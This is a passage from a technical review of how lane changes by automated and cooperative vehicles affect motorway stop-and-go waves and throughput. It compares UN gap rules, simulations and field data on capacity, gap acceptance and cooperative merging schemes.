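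Comparing lane changes with similar traffic in which nobody changes lane, as Hou and colleagues did in Japan, helps to show whether a lane change caused a slowdown or only coincided with it. To show that a lane change caused a whole wave, researchers would need to know what the same queue would have done without it, which they can only estimate.

Limiting lane changes should reduce stop-and-go waves if lane changes cause them, but not if lane changes are mostly a symptom of congestion. In either case, individual drivers might lose little speed, since Gao and Levinson found that changing lanes usually brought no significant gain in speed, except at 45 to 50 km/h.

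### Capacity drop at a merge

A stop-and-go wave does not necessarily reduce throughput. In Mauch and Cassidy's data, the oscillations shifted the tail of the queue back and forth by at most about 16 vehicle spacings, but they had no effect downstream of the bottleneck, which let through as many vehicles as before.

The lasting loss comes from a capacity drop, the fall in a bottleneck's outflow once a queue has formed there. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) cites drops of 3 to 20% at weaving sections, where entering and leaving traffic cross. Suppose a merge can pass 4,000 vehicles an hour before a queue forms but only 3,600 afterwards, a drop of 10%. If 3,900 arrive each hour, traffic flows freely until something causes a queue. The queue then grows by 300 vehicles an hour and shrinks only when arrivals fall below 3,600.

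In this situation, one brief disturbance can affect traffic for the rest of the rush hour. The total delay from a lane change then depends less on the few seconds its followers lose than on whether it triggers a queue at the merge.

Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad (2005), in *Increasing the capacity of an isolated merge by metering its on-ramp*, filmed how capacity dropped at one freeway merge. A queue formed in the shoulder lane, next to the on-ramp. Drivers then changed lanes to get around it, the slow traffic spread across the freeway, and total outflow fell.

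The researchers also used signals on the slip road to limit how many vehicles entered, which reduced the shoulder-lane queue. High outflow often returned to the median lane, the one furthest from the slip road. When they let more vehicles in, high outflow could return in all lanes, though never for more than 13 minutes.

This experiment is better evidence of cause than a correlation, because the researchers changed the conditions themselves. But the signals affected the inflow as well as the lane changes, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the lane changes. It also concerns human drivers leaving a slow lane, and many of those lane changes were probably discretionary.

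An automated car that respected the UN critical distance could still contribute to such a drop, because the rule protects the follower from hard braking but does not limit the gap that opens ahead of the car. If the car leaves a queue at 30 km/h for a lane moving at 80 km/h, it needs a rear gap of 46 m with the shorter reaction time. If it then accelerates at 1 m/s², it takes 14 s to reach the speed of the new lane, and the gap ahead of it grows by 96 m. Traffic at 80 km/h covers that distance in 4.3 s, enough time for two more vehicles to pass.

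### Automated followers

As more of the vehicles behind a lane change use adaptive cruise control, it has a growing effect on whether a wave grows. Lyu and colleagues summarise several field studies of commercial systems, which found that the systems kept cautious gaps, responded late and were string-unstable, meaning that changes in speed can amplify as they pass from one vehicle to the next. This amplification was more likely at low speeds.

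Most of these tests used short lines of vehicles. The cruise-control experiments listed by Ji and colleagues used between 2 and 11 vehicles each. A line that short is long enough to detect a strong overreaction, but a gain of 1.01 per vehicle amplifies a slowdown by only about 10% over ten followers, which ordinary variations in speed can hide.

Lyu and colleagues simulated longer lines. They fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to more than ten million short recordings of human-driven and automated vehicles following one another, then used the results to generate lines of 100 vehicles with different shares of automated vehicles. For each line, they calculated how much a disturbance would grow from the first vehicle to the last. For the mixture with the worst result, the table gives the amplification that only one line in 20 exceeded.

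| Speed of traffic | Amplification over 100 vehicles | Slowest-growing traffic swings affected |
|---|---|---|
| 36 km/h | About 3.5 times | Periods of about a minute or longer |
| 72 km/h | About 1.4 times | About ten minutes or longer |
| 108 km/h | Less than 1.05 times | About 26 minutes or longer |

An amplification of 3.5 over the whole line corresponds to an average gain of only 1.013 per follower. Amplification was generally highest when most vehicles were automated and drove directly behind one another, because their similar weaknesses added up. Human drivers between them partly interrupted the growth.

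At 36 km/h, the automated vehicles kept longer time gaps than the human drivers, but disturbances still grew. Lyu and colleagues conclude that even longer gaps would reduce capacity "without necessarily removing this amplification". They recommend improving how the automated vehicle responds to speed changes by the vehicle ahead.

For the modelled driver from the start of this section, raising the preferred time gap from 1.5 to 2 s at 30 km/h reduces the highest gain from 1.02 to 1.01, which is still too high for the line of vehicles to be stable. Stability requires a gap of about 3 s, which reduces the flow at that speed from 1,580 to about 950 vehicles an hour. Doubling the model's maximum acceleration from 1 to 2 m/s² makes every response stronger and stabilises the line without changing the gap.

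Each recording in the study lasted only four seconds, so the response to slow disturbances, such as a swing that takes a minute, is an extrapolation from the model. The comparison between speeds is also less certain because the automated vehicles drove in different environments and the high-speed data came largely from highways.

Lyu and colleagues excluded lane changes. In Hou and colleagues' data, the disturbance from a single lane change lasted about 24 s, so only its slower components fall in the range that these automated followers amplify. Repeated lane changes at the same place could produce a slower and more sustained disturbance.

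### The step that nobody has measured

No published study appears to have tracked a disturbance from an assisted or automated lane change, with a known rear gap, through the vehicles behind until it became a stop-and-go wave. The closest studies each lack part of this evidence. Mattas and colleagues knew which system changed lanes and the size of the rear gap, but measured only the new follower's braking. Hou and colleagues followed disturbances further upstream, but only from lane changes by human drivers, and they did not trace any into a lasting wave. The I-24 recordings contain hundreds of waves whose origin is unknown.

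No one has measured how often the braking behind an assisted lane change starts a wave in dense traffic, or how much that frequency changes if the rear gap is 40 m instead of 25 m.

Data for such a study may already exist. *Third Generation Simulation Data (TGSIM) I-90/I-94 Moving Trajectories*, a US government dataset, gives vehicle positions every tenth of a second, recorded from a helicopter that followed level 2 cars one at a time through evening rush-hour traffic. The researchers chose a stretch with many entrances and exits to study lane changes. The data could show the rear gap and how the first followers responded. But the helicopter flew forward with the car while any wave would have travelled backward, so the wave would soon have left the helicopter's view.

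## How stricter limits change throughput

A stricter limit rules out more gaps in the next lane. Cars then wait longer to change lanes, but each lane change causes less braking. Either effect can outweigh the other: traffic sped up in one simulation of a German motorway when automated vehicles kept the UN distance, but slowed down in a simulation of city streets in Hannover when automated vehicles required larger gaps.

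### How many openings are long enough

Suppose the target lane moves at 80 km/h, and a car at the same speed wants one second to the new leader and one second to the new follower. The lengths of two cars add about 0.4 s, so the new follower must be at least 2.4 s behind the new leader, measured front to front. If vehicles arrive at random, the share of headways longer than t seconds is

share = e^(−q × t)

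where q is the flow in vehicles per second. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, q is 0.5 and 30% of headways reach 2.4 s. Taking half a second off the rear gap lowers the requirement to 1.9 s, which 39% of headways reach. The car then has almost 30% more openings to choose from.

Drivers in dense traffic keep some distance from the vehicle ahead, so their spacing is not random. The formula implies that 22% of vehicles follow within half a second, measured front to front. At 80 km/h that leaves less than 7 m between bumpers, and few drivers follow so closely. A better model gives every vehicle a minimum headway of one second and lets the rest vary at random. The share of headways longer than t seconds is then e^(−(t − 1) / (m − 1)), where m is the average headway in seconds.

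| Flow in the lane | Random arrivals: 2.4 s or more | Random arrivals: 1.9 s or more | One-second minimum: 2.4 s or more | One-second minimum: 1.9 s or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 per hour | 45% | 53% | 50% | 64% |
| 1,800 per hour | 30% | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| 2,100 per hour | 25% | 33% | 14% | 28% |
| 2,400 per hour | 20% | 28% | 6% | 17% |

In the second model, shortening the required gap by half a second increases the number of openings by about 30% at 1,200 vehicles an hour and nearly triples it at 2,400. The same limit therefore rules out few openings in light traffic but most of them in a lane near capacity.

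Real traffic also differs from both models in other ways. Faster vehicles catch up with slower ones and travel in bunches, which leaves long openings between the bunches and hardly any inside them. Hofinger, Haberl and colleagues (2022) also found in Swiss and Austrian detector data that lorries keep longer time gaps than cars (*Symbiotische Simulationsplattform zur Anpassung der verkehrlichen Regelungen für das automatisierte Fahren*).

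Their report also gives video measurements from German motorways. Cars entering at an on-ramp used openings of 103 m on average, and one in ten used less than 45 m. On a weaving section, the average was 78 m and one in ten used less than 30 m. The averages depend mostly on how busy the road was, so the short openings are better evidence of what drivers will accept. An automated car that keeps one second ahead and behind at 80 km/h needs 49 m, so it would have refused the shortest of these openings.

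### What it costs to wait

New openings reach a waiting car only if it travels at a different speed from the target lane. Suppose a car travels at 80 km/h next to a lane carrying 1,800 vehicles an hour at 100 km/h. That lane holds 18 vehicles per kilometre, so one passes the car every 10 s. If the car needs the critical distance of 30 m behind it and a one-second gap to the new leader, about one opening in three is long enough, assuming random arrivals. A usable opening therefore passes every 30 s, in which time the car travels 670 m. If the required gap behind is half a second shorter, a usable opening passes every 25 s.

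If the car travels at 95 km/h, vehicles pass it only every 40 s, and it meets a usable opening about every two minutes, or after more than 3 km of driving. If it exactly matches the speed of the next lane, it stays beside the same opening until it speeds up or slows down. The wait matters little to a driver who only wants to go faster, because the next lane offers hardly any gain, but it is a problem for a driver who needs to reach an exit.

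A car making a seven-second lane change from an on-ramp at 80 km/h needs about 100 m from the first sideways movement until it has left its old lane. On a 300 m acceleration lane, that leaves 200 m, or 9 s, to find an opening. At the same speeds and flow, only about one vehicle passes in that time, so the car can consider two openings. If each has a one-in-three chance of being long enough, both are too short in 44% of cases. If the required gap behind the car is half a second shorter, this falls to 35%. Human drivers use less road for the movement itself. In the German videos, cars entering the motorway changed lane within 52 m on average at the on-ramp and 62 m on the weaving section.

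If a car stops at the end of the lane and its own acceleration is not counted, the UN formula requires 140 m to a follower travelling at 100 km/h, almost five times the distance the car needed at 80 km/h. A gap that long appears every half minute if vehicles arrive at random, but the wait is more than two and a half minutes if they keep a minimum headway of one second. During that wait, a limit meant to spare one driver some braking makes several others stop behind the car on the ramp.

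Missed exits are easy to overlook in traffic statistics because they can increase the throughput measured beyond the exit. A car that cannot reach its exit has to drive on to the next one, and a detector along the way counts it as one more vehicle served.

### Large gaps ahead invite other drivers in

A cautious car also leaves space that others can take. At speeds above 60 km/h, Regulation 157 requires a time gap of 1.6 s to the vehicle ahead, or 44 m at 100 km/h, according to *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO* (Alms, Couéraud and Wagner, 2024). Human drivers move into much shorter gaps, with a median of about 8 m in an analysis of more than 3,000 lane changes cited in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026). Each time someone moves in, the automated car has to drop back to restore its distance, and the vehicles behind it slow down too.

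Song (2026), in *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, treats a cut-in as a game between two drivers. The human driver who wants to cut in moves first and predicts how the vehicle behind will respond. This driver expects an automated vehicle to brake, and so sees almost no risk, but expects a human-driven vehicle to hold its speed, and so gives up. Over a certain range of gaps, which Song calls the "exploitation window", the same driver would therefore cut in ahead of an automated car but not a human-driven one.

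Song estimates the effect on a whole road by converting the frequency of these cut-ins into a friction term in a traffic flow model. Capacity is lowest when about 45% of vehicles are automated. A minimum near the middle makes sense because this kind of cut-in needs a human driver to move in and an automated car to give way, and such pairs are most common when there are about as many human-driven cars as automated ones.

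The size of the effect is uncertain because the result comes from theory and simulation. The model assumes that human followers will not yield and that the driver knows for certain that an automated car will. Real followers are more willing to yield. In the recordings from Nanjing described earlier, the driver behind closed the gap and overtook the merging car in only about 5% of cases. If human followers usually yield too, automated cars lose less by yielding.

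### The UN distance on a German motorway

Mattas, Albano and colleagues tested the UN rule itself, first against drone recordings and then in a simulation. The recordings, made at six places on motorways near Cologne, contain 7,832 lane changes. In 43% of them, the new follower was closer than the critical distance when the car changing lanes crossed the line. The rule does not bind human drivers, so these lane changes were not illegal.

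The team then plotted flow against density for each recording and direction of travel. Below 15 vehicles per kilometre per lane, the share of short-gap lane changes made no visible difference to flow. At higher densities, flow was lower where more than half of the lane changes fell short of the UN distance.

That pattern would appear if short gaps caused breakdowns, but also if congestion pushed drivers into shorter gaps. Mattas and colleagues say they cannot tell the two explanations apart from the data, and that both may be true. They do show one case in which a car moved in, the driver behind slowed down and a wave travelled upstream.

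The simulation used the most congested recording, which covers 434 m of road for just under 20 minutes, with 13.6% lorries. Cars had an average desired speed of 108 km/h and lorries 83 km/h. All vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model and changed lanes under a version of MOBIL without the politeness factor. They changed lanes if they would gain at least 0.55 m/s² of acceleration, with a small bias towards the right-hand lane.

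Automated vehicles drove in the same way, except that after deciding to change lanes, they compared the rear gap with the critical distance and stayed in their lane if the gap was too short. The team raised the share of automated vehicles from 0 to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points and ran each case 30 times.

As the share of automated vehicles grew, speeds rose sharply and density fell, with a clear benefit already at 20%. Flow rose only slightly. The average number of lane changes stayed almost the same, although each had become harder to carry out. Mattas and colleagues suggest that the smoother traffic had more space between vehicles, so cars could still find room to change lanes.

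This is the only simulation here that switches the UN rule on and off without changing anything else. It does not measure capacity, because vehicles entered at the recorded rate in every run and flow therefore could not rise much. The result shows that the road could still carry the recorded traffic under the rule, but not how much more it could have carried. Flow equals density times speed, so at nearly constant flow the fall in density and the rise in speed are the same result.

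The simulated section is also only 434 m long. A vehicle at 60 km/h crosses it in 26 s, so a car that needs to wait a minute for a gap leaves the simulation first. A wave moving upstream at 20 km/h crosses it in 78 s. The simulation included only discretionary lane changes, so no car had to reach an exit or leave a lane that was ending.

The simulated benefit of preventing short-gap lane changes is probably too large. The study describes the standard Intelligent Driver Model without a correction for relaxation, and without that correction, these lane changes would disturb simulated traffic more than they disturb real traffic.

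### Allowing short gaps for a few seconds at an on-ramp

Drivers at an on-ramp cannot delay the lane change for long. *Non-Compliant Behaviour of Automated Vehicles in a Mixed Traffic Environment* (Mischinger-Rodziewicz, Hofbaur and colleagues, 2025) simulates on-ramp traffic in which automated vehicles may keep less than their normal time gap for three to five seconds.

The idea came from the project that Hofinger and colleagues describe, which involved some of the same researchers. They cite a ruling by the higher regional court in Hamm, Germany, that drivers are liable for following too closely only if they do so for at least three seconds. Their software plans a path into the next lane, predicts how surrounding vehicles will move and calculates how long the gap would stay below the norm. If that time is short enough, the car may change lanes. During the lane change, the cruise control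 allows the shorter gap, and the system checks at every step whether the exemption still applies.

A car that stays in its lane can also use the exemption, so it does not have to restore its full gap as soon as another vehicle moves in ahead. This amounts to a programmed form of relaxation.

The exemption applies to the time gap. A separate setting limits how hard a lane change may make a faster follower brake, and its default in the 2022 project was 0.5 m/s², a sixth of the UN value. Users could set a higher limit for merging than for overtaking, since drivers usually accept braking harder for a car that has to merge. The on-ramp simulation therefore tests temporary short gaps, not the UN critical distance.

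The table shows the cases in which half of all vehicles were automated, next to traffic with human drivers only.

| Normal time gap of automated vehicles | Short gaps allowed | Main-road travel time (human drivers = 100) | Main-road queue | Ramp queue | Duration of ramp congestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers only | – | 100 | 1.75 km | 0.78 km | 33 min |
| 0.9 s | No | 77 | 0.76 km | 0.95 km | 23 min |
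| 0.9 s | 0.6 s for up to 3 s | 78 | 0.70 km | 1.10 km | 24 min |
| 1.35 s | No | 96 | 1.18 km | 1.77 km | 43 min |
| 1.35 s | 0.8 s for up to 4 s | 100 | 1.80 km | 1.37 km | 42 min |
| 1.8 s | No | 141 | 2.75 km | 1.89 km | 70 min |
| 1.8 s | 1.0 s for up to 5 s | 142 | 2.75 km | 1.54 km | 59 min |

With a normal time gap of 1.8 s, the exemption shortened the ramp queue by almost a fifth and hardly affected the main road. At 1.35 s it mostly moved congestion from the ramp to the main road: the ramp queue shrank by 0.40 km and the main-road queue grew by 0.62 km. At 0.9 s the ramp queue became slightly longer. With a quarter of the vehicles automated, the exemption shortened the ramp queue at the two longer time gaps, from 1.48 to 1.11 km and from 1.38 to 1.18 km, while the main-road queue grew a little.

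The normal time gap mattered far more. Without the exemption, doubling it from 0.9 to 1.8 s lengthened main-road travel time by 82% and doubled the ramp queue. Lower lane capacity explains much of this. At 100 km/h, a lane of identical cars can carry about 3,390 vehicles an hour with time gaps of 0.9 s, 2,380 with 1.35 s and 1,840 with 1.8 s. Regulation 157's gap of 1.6 s gives about 2,040. Once the main road is full, a more permissive merging rule can only change which vehicles wait.

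The exemption may also appear to have little effect because few vehicles could use it to merge. Only a fifth of the automated vehicles could merge automatically, which is a tenth of all vehicles when half the traffic is automated. The rest merged according to the simulator's model of human lane changing.

*Impacts of Automated Vehicle Feature Integration* (Minnesota Transportation Research, 2025) also attributes a loss of throughput mainly to conservative following gaps. In its simulations, throughput fell by 58.4% when every vehicle used adaptive cruise control. Longer gaps alone would cause a loss that large only if headways became 2.4 times as long, so they are probably not the whole explanation. The wider spacing also made the signals that metered vehicles onto the road less efficient.

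### More cautious lane changes in a city

Most simulations change both the car-following and the lane-changing behaviour of automated vehicles. In *Exploring the impact of automated vehicles lane-changing behavior on urban network efficiency*, Pelizza, Orsini and colleagues (2023) changed only the lane-change settings and kept the car-following behaviour of human drivers. They ran a model of a Hannover district with 84 junctions, 46 of them with traffic lights, in the open-source traffic simulator SUMO.

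The automated vehicles required larger gaps to change lanes than the human drivers did, but they moved over earlier when their lane was about to end and changed lanes for a smaller gain in speed. Even so, the number of lane changes fell as the share of automated vehicles grew, by 26.9% when all vehicles were automated. When half the vehicles were automated, they made only 42.8% of the lane changes.

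With full automation, travel time rose by 7.35% (about 21 seconds per trip) and average speed fell by 6.17%. To find the network's maximum flow, Pelizza and colleagues ran further simulations, raising demand until the streets were saturated. The maximum fell by 3.65%, from 393 to 379 vehicles an hour per lane. The losses were small but consistent across the runs, and the researchers attribute them to longer waits for acceptable gaps.

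Unlike the German motorway simulation, this method raises demand and so measures a maximum flow. But the team changed four settings together, so the results don't isolate the effect of the larger gaps. Three of the settings made automated vehicles seek lane changes more readily, which may have hidden some of the flow lost to the gap requirement, or increased the loss by leaving more cars waiting.

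The streets had speed limits of 30 to 50 km/h, and drivers had to be in the correct lane at junctions. Such a limit could therefore reduce throughput less on an open motorway. But Pelizza and colleagues also cite a motorway simulation by Berrazouane and colleagues, with gap settings from the same source, in which maximum flow fell as the share of automated vehicles grew.

### Flow along lanes and flow between them

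In the 1990s, researchers planning highways for fully automated traffic faced a related problem. The more densely they packed vehicles within each lane, the less room vehicles had to change lanes. Flow along lanes and flow between lanes therefore compete for the same road space.

By a rough calculation, a lane of automated cars with one-second time gaps at 100 km/h can carry about 3,100 vehicles an hour if none of them changes lane. Suppose a car changing lane takes up a place in both lanes for 10 s, including the time to open the new gap and close the old one. If every car changes lane once every 2 km, each takes up 1.14 places on average, and capacity falls to about 2,720 vehicles an hour. With one lane change per kilometre, capacity falls to about 2,420, or to about 2,190 if each lane change takes up both places for 15 s.

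A strict limit can increase throughput by preventing lane changes, which leaves more room for traffic along the lanes. But it can reduce throughput when cars have to change lanes anyway, because each car must then reserve more space or hold it for longer.

In Ioannou and Monteiro's simulation of a ramp and an exit, described earlier, automated vehicles that accepted no risk produced more flow in congestion than human drivers but completed far fewer lane changes. Looking only at flow can therefore mislead a motorway operator, because flow can improve even though drivers who need to exit might be worse off.

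### Why the simulations disagree

| Simulation | Lane changes | What the researchers varied | Effect of stricter behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattas and colleagues | Discretionary, on open motorway | The UN rear distance | Higher speed, almost the same flow |
| Ioannou and Monteiro | At a ramp and an exit | The accepted collision risk | Lower flow at moderate demand |
| Mischinger-Rodziewicz and colleagues | At an on-ramp | Brief short gaps and the normal time gap | Mostly longer ramp queues |
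| Pelizza and colleagues | All kinds, on city streets | Four lane-change settings | Longer trips and lower maximum flow |

Much of the disagreement comes from the type of lane change. The only clear benefit from stricter limits came on a road where no vehicle had to change lanes. Refusing a short gap there avoids a disturbance and slightly delays one driver. At a ramp or before a junction, the car still has to change lanes, so refusing the gap postpones the disturbance and may make it worse, because the car loses speed while it waits.

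The effect on throughput also depends on traffic density. In the German recordings, short gaps made no visible difference to flow at densities below 15 vehicles per kilometre. Just below capacity, preventing one slowdown may keep a queue from forming. Once a queue fills the road, short gaps mainly move the delay from the ramp to the main road, as in the on-ramp simulation with time gaps of 1.35 s.

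A manufacturer that chooses a cautious lane-change limit will often also choose a long time gap to the vehicle ahead. If researchers change both, they cannot attribute the lost capacity to the lane-change limit, and the on-ramp results suggest that most of the loss comes from the time gap.

Demand is a further reason, because when inflow is fixed at a level the road can handle, a better or worse rule raises or lowers speed but hardly changes flow. Only a simulation that raises demand until traffic breaks down can measure maximum throughput.

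The models of the new follower err in opposite directions. The Intelligent Driver Model without relaxation overreacts to a short gap. In SUMO, the follower starts to adapt as soon as the other car begins changing lanes, and the program adjusts both vehicles' speeds so that the lane change succeeds. Alms and colleagues found that SUMO also lacks a proper reaction time.

One study compared SUMO with four models from the debate over Regulation 157 in difficult high-speed cut-ins. Collisions occurred in 9.9% of cases with SUMO and 26.9% with the regulation's model of a careful human driver. Following vehicles in SUMO adapt so easily that short gaps seem to cause little disruption. The simulator therefore shows the waiting that a strict limit causes but may miss some of the braking that the limit prevents. The estimated losses in Hannover may be too high for this reason, and so may the estimated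 gains on the German motorway.

Simulation software also restricts what researchers test. According to Baumann's *Simulation automatisierter Fahrzeuge in PTV Vissim* (2025), the automated lane-change function in the Vissim simulator covers only discretionary lane changes such as overtaking. Researchers who want an automated car to merge have to write their own model, as the on-ramp team did, or let the car merge like a human driver.

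Recent simulations tend to measure either safety or flow. *Planning Autonomous Vehicle Maneuvering in Work Zones Through Game-Theoretic Trajectory Generation* (2026) changed the lane-change logic at roadworks and counted conflicts, meaning encounters close to a collision. The new logic reduced conflicts by about 35% with level 2 vehicles but made no measurable difference with level 4 vehicles, which had far fewer to begin with. These counts do not show whether traffic passed the roadworks faster.

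No simulation from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary the rear-gap limit alone on a motorway and report both conflicts and flow. Ioannou and Monteiro came closest in 2022, when they varied the collision risk that automated vehicles would accept. At moderate demand, a small relaxation restored all the lost flow, while a larger one added risk without increasing flow further. If real roads behave the same way, the best limit is slightly looser than the strictest one.

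## Opening gaps by cooperation between vehicles

A car that cannot find a long enough gap can request that another vehicle open one. If the vehicle that will end up behind it drops back gently before the lane change, the car keeps its full safety margin and no vehicle has to brake sharply. But the vehicle behind still has to drop back as far as it would without cooperation, and this takes time.

Suppose both lanes move at 80 km/h and the future new follower is 33 m behind the vehicle ahead of it, a time gap of 1.5 s. A car 4.5 m long that wants one second ahead and one second behind needs 49 m, so the follower has to open another 16 m. If it slows evenly for half of the available time T and speeds up again for the other half, it has to brake at

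a = 4 × 16 / T²

and its speed drops by 2 × 16 / T at the lowest point.

| Time to open the gap | Braking | Largest drop in speed | Distance the waiting car travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 7.1 m/s² | 38 km/h | 67 m |
| 7 s | 1.3 m/s² | 16 km/h | 156 m |
| 10 s | 0.6 m/s² | 12 km/h | 222 m |
| 20 s | 0.2 m/s² | 6 km/h | 444 m |

To open the gap within the 3 s of indicating that UN Regulation 171 normally requires, the follower would have to brake as hard as in an emergency. With 20 s, it only has to ease off the accelerator, but the two vehicles must agree on the gap almost half a kilometre before the lane change.

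The follower loses 16 m in every row of the table, as do vehicles behind it that have no spare room. Opening the gap gently removes the abrupt part of the disturbance but leaves the slow part, which the automated followers modelled by Lyu and colleagues amplified in slow traffic. Cooperation therefore protects the new follower more reliably than it protects the traffic behind.

### One scheme, step by step

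*Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Ioannou and Monteiro, 2020) presents a complete scheme designed for the California Department of Transportation. The scheme's central idea is that the car that will end up behind the lane-changing car behaves as if the lane change had already happened.

1. Request. The car announces by radio that it wants to change lane and gives a priority: urgent to escape danger, high for merging, medium for reaching an exit, low for gaining speed. Such messages go out ten times a second and reach about 500 m. A vehicle that receives two requests favours the higher priority, or the earlier request if the priorities are equal.
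2. Reply. The vehicles in range send their speed, size, mass and braking ability, and state whether they are willing to cooperate.
3. Choice of partner. If a long enough gap already exists, the car uses it. Otherwise it names one vehicle as its new follower and sends that vehicle its own data, so that the follower can work out how much room to make.
4. Virtual leader. The car now follows two vehicles at once, the one ahead in its own lane and the new leader in the target lane. The new follower also follows two, its real leader and the car that wants to move in. Each vehicle calculates an acceleration for both of its leaders and applies the lower one.
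5. Gap opening. The new follower drops back until it has a safe distance to the car, which meanwhile adjusts its distance to both vehicles ahead.
6. Movement. The car checks all three gaps with its own sensors and moves over only when they are long enough. It needs extra distance to the vehicles ahead because tyres that are steering have less grip left for braking. In their examples, Ioannou and Monteiro halve the available braking from 8 to 4 m/s² during the lane change.
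7. Abort. The car keeps comparing its sensors, the radio messages and its own prediction of where the others should be. It treats a source as faulty if that source disagrees with at least half of the others. With fewer than two working sensors, it aborts and asks the driver to take over. If the radio fails, it may continue with longer gaps, provided that its sensors can see either the other vehicle or the whole of the required gap.

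A follower has to respond to a virtual leader more gently than ordinary cruise control would. When the two are almost alongside each other, the distance between them along the road is close to zero, and ordinary cruise control would brake as hard as possible. The scheme therefore limits this braking to a comfortable level and sets a minimum speed for the follower.

It also makes the car and its new follower match speeds before the car moves over. If the target lane were 20 km/h faster and the gap took 10 s to open, the follower would have to start opening it 56 m behind the car, and the gap would have to draw level with the car just as it finished opening. Matching speeds avoids this problem, but the common speed is that of the slower of the two vehicles ahead. A follower in a lane at 100 km/h therefore has to slow, though gently, to 80 km/h if the car's own lane is moving at 80 km/h. The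 new leader keeps driving at 100 km/h, so the empty road behind it grows by 28 m during a five-second lane change alone.

### What the California simulations tested

Ioannou and Monteiro ran their controller in a detailed simulation of a platoon, a group of vehicles that use radio to follow each other closely. The platoon's three cars changed lanes between four other cars while both lanes were full. They could move over all at once, in sequence from front to back, or in sequence from back to front.

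The researchers measured how much road the manoeuvre reserved and left empty, and for how long, in metres multiplied by seconds. A value of 10,234 is equivalent to about 112 m of road left empty for 91 s.

| Order of lane changes | Duration, equal lane speeds | Empty road, equal lane speeds | Duration, target lane 14 km/h faster | Empty road, target lane 14 km/h faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 91 s | 10,234 m·s | 85 s | 8,826 m·s |
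| Front car first | 91 s | 8,026 m·s | 85 s | 5,750 m·s |
| Rear car first | 114 s | 9,237 m·s | 98 s | 7,810 m·s |

Sending the front car first left the least road unused, because each car moved into the new gap as soon as there was room for it. Sending the rear car first was slower but required the least acceleration and braking. The follower in the new lane only had to make room for one car, which then made room for the rest of its platoon. That order did not work for a move into a slower lane, where the platoon had not finished changing lanes after two minutes.

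Each car in a platoon also needs a longer gap to the car ahead before it steers into the next lane. If all the cars widen their gaps at once, each has to drop back both to open its own gap and to make up for the car ahead dropping back, so the slowdown grows along the platoon even though the cruise control is string stable. Ioannou and Monteiro therefore let each car start widening its gap only when the car ahead has settled.

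Their best-known results come from a different experiment, a Vissim simulation of 16 km of the I-710 in which an incident closed the middle of three lanes. More vehicles arrived than the two open lanes could carry. Compared with uncontrolled traffic, travel time fell by 16 to 22% and the number of stops by 89%, from about 16 per vehicle to fewer than two. The flow in each open lane rose from about 2,400 to 2,800 vehicles an hour.

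Vissim's driver model could not make vehicles request or open gaps, so Ioannou and Monteiro imitated cooperation in that simulation with two kinds of road sign. One kind advised drivers to change lane about a kilometre before the closure, and the other lowered the speed limit in small steps over the last 5 km. They used trucks to represent platoons. US DOT's *Simulation Models Suggest that Cooperative Lane Change Maneuvers Among Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) attributes the gains to control of gaps and lane changes without mentioning that the simulation used road signs instead.

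The Vissim experiment is better evidence for early warnings and gradual speed limits than for cooperation between vehicles. A road operator can provide those warnings and limits without a radio link between cars. The platoon simulation did run the cooperative controller, but it included only seven vehicles and did not compare them with vehicles that didn't cooperate.

### The nearest partner is often the wrong one

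Chavez Armijos and colleagues simulated cooperating vehicles in traffic on a straight two-lane road 4 km long. Their controller picks the pair of neighbours that the lane change would disrupt least. In the simulation, a vehicle in the slow lane travelled at 58 km/h and the cars behind it tried to overtake.

The researchers compared this controller with human drivers who did not cooperate, and with automated cars that simply cooperated with their nearest neighbours.

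| Vehicles arriving per hour | Throughput without cooperation | With the nearest pair | With the least disrupted pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 975 | 1,015 | 1,017 |
| 3,000 | 1,155 | 1,176 | 1,251 |
| 4,000 | 1,170 | 1,189 | 1,350 |
| 5,000 | 1,170 | 1,203 | 1,380 |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of up to 16%, and its detailed results show 18% at the highest demand. Cooperation with the nearest pair of vehicles brought only 2 to 4%, so in busy traffic most of the benefit came from choosing which pair to cooperate with.

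The earlier version of the controller ignored lost speed. After a follower slowed down to admit one car, it became the easiest vehicle for the next car to enter in front of, and it slowed again. Each lane change was quick, but the fast lane became congested. The newer version prevents the follower from ending the manoeuvre far below the speed of its lane.

The throughput figures are useful for comparing the three cases but probably do not measure capacity. The count lasted only 240 s, and at the lowest demand it recorded about half of the arriving vehicles. It may have started while the road was still empty, since vehicles need two minutes or more to reach the measuring point.

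The cooperating cars also drove very close together, with a minimum time gap that averaged 0.6 s, measured between vehicle centres. At 122 km/h, the speed at which vehicles entered the road, this leaves about 18 m between bumpers, roughly half of what the UN one-second rule requires. Some of the gain may come from these shorter gaps. Showing that cooperation raises throughput without reducing the safety margin would require repeating the comparison with the same minimum gap in every case.

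### Choosing lanes with shared information

Vehicles can also use radio messages to decide which lane to take, so that fewer need a gap later. In *FORESEE*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026) simulated a rule that sorts vehicles into lanes by their drivers' preferred speeds. Each car receives the speeds of vehicles up to 500 m ahead and takes the lowest speed in a lane as that lane's speed.

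For example, if the slowest vehicle in the right-hand lane travels at 80 km/h, the rule multiplies this speed by 1.3 and subtracts a small margin, which gives a threshold of about 102 km/h. A car moves right if its driver's desired speed is below this threshold. Without the factor of 1.3, too few vehicles would leave the left-hand lanes.

FORESEE raised the average speed from 87.2 to 91.7 km/h, with fewer lane changes, at 20 vehicles per kilometre per lane on a 5 km loop with three lanes in each direction and 20% trucks. The baseline was MOBIL with a politeness factor of 1, so its drivers already considered how their lane changes affected others. FORESEE also had a stricter limit on the new follower's braking, 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s².

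At very low densities, speeds hardly differed because drivers could overtake freely under either rule. At very high densities, vehicles could not find enough gaps under either rule. Sorting helped more when a stationary obstacle blocked the right-hand lane. Connected vehicles moved over well before they reached the queue, and the number stuck behind the obstacle fell to between a quarter and a sixth.

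Molina-Masegosa and colleagues calculate that the higher speed raises road capacity by 532 vehicles an hour. Multiplying the density by the gain in speed gives about 90 vehicles an hour for each lane, or 540 for all six. But the number of vehicles on the loop was fixed, so the simulation did not test how much traffic the road could carry before flow broke down.

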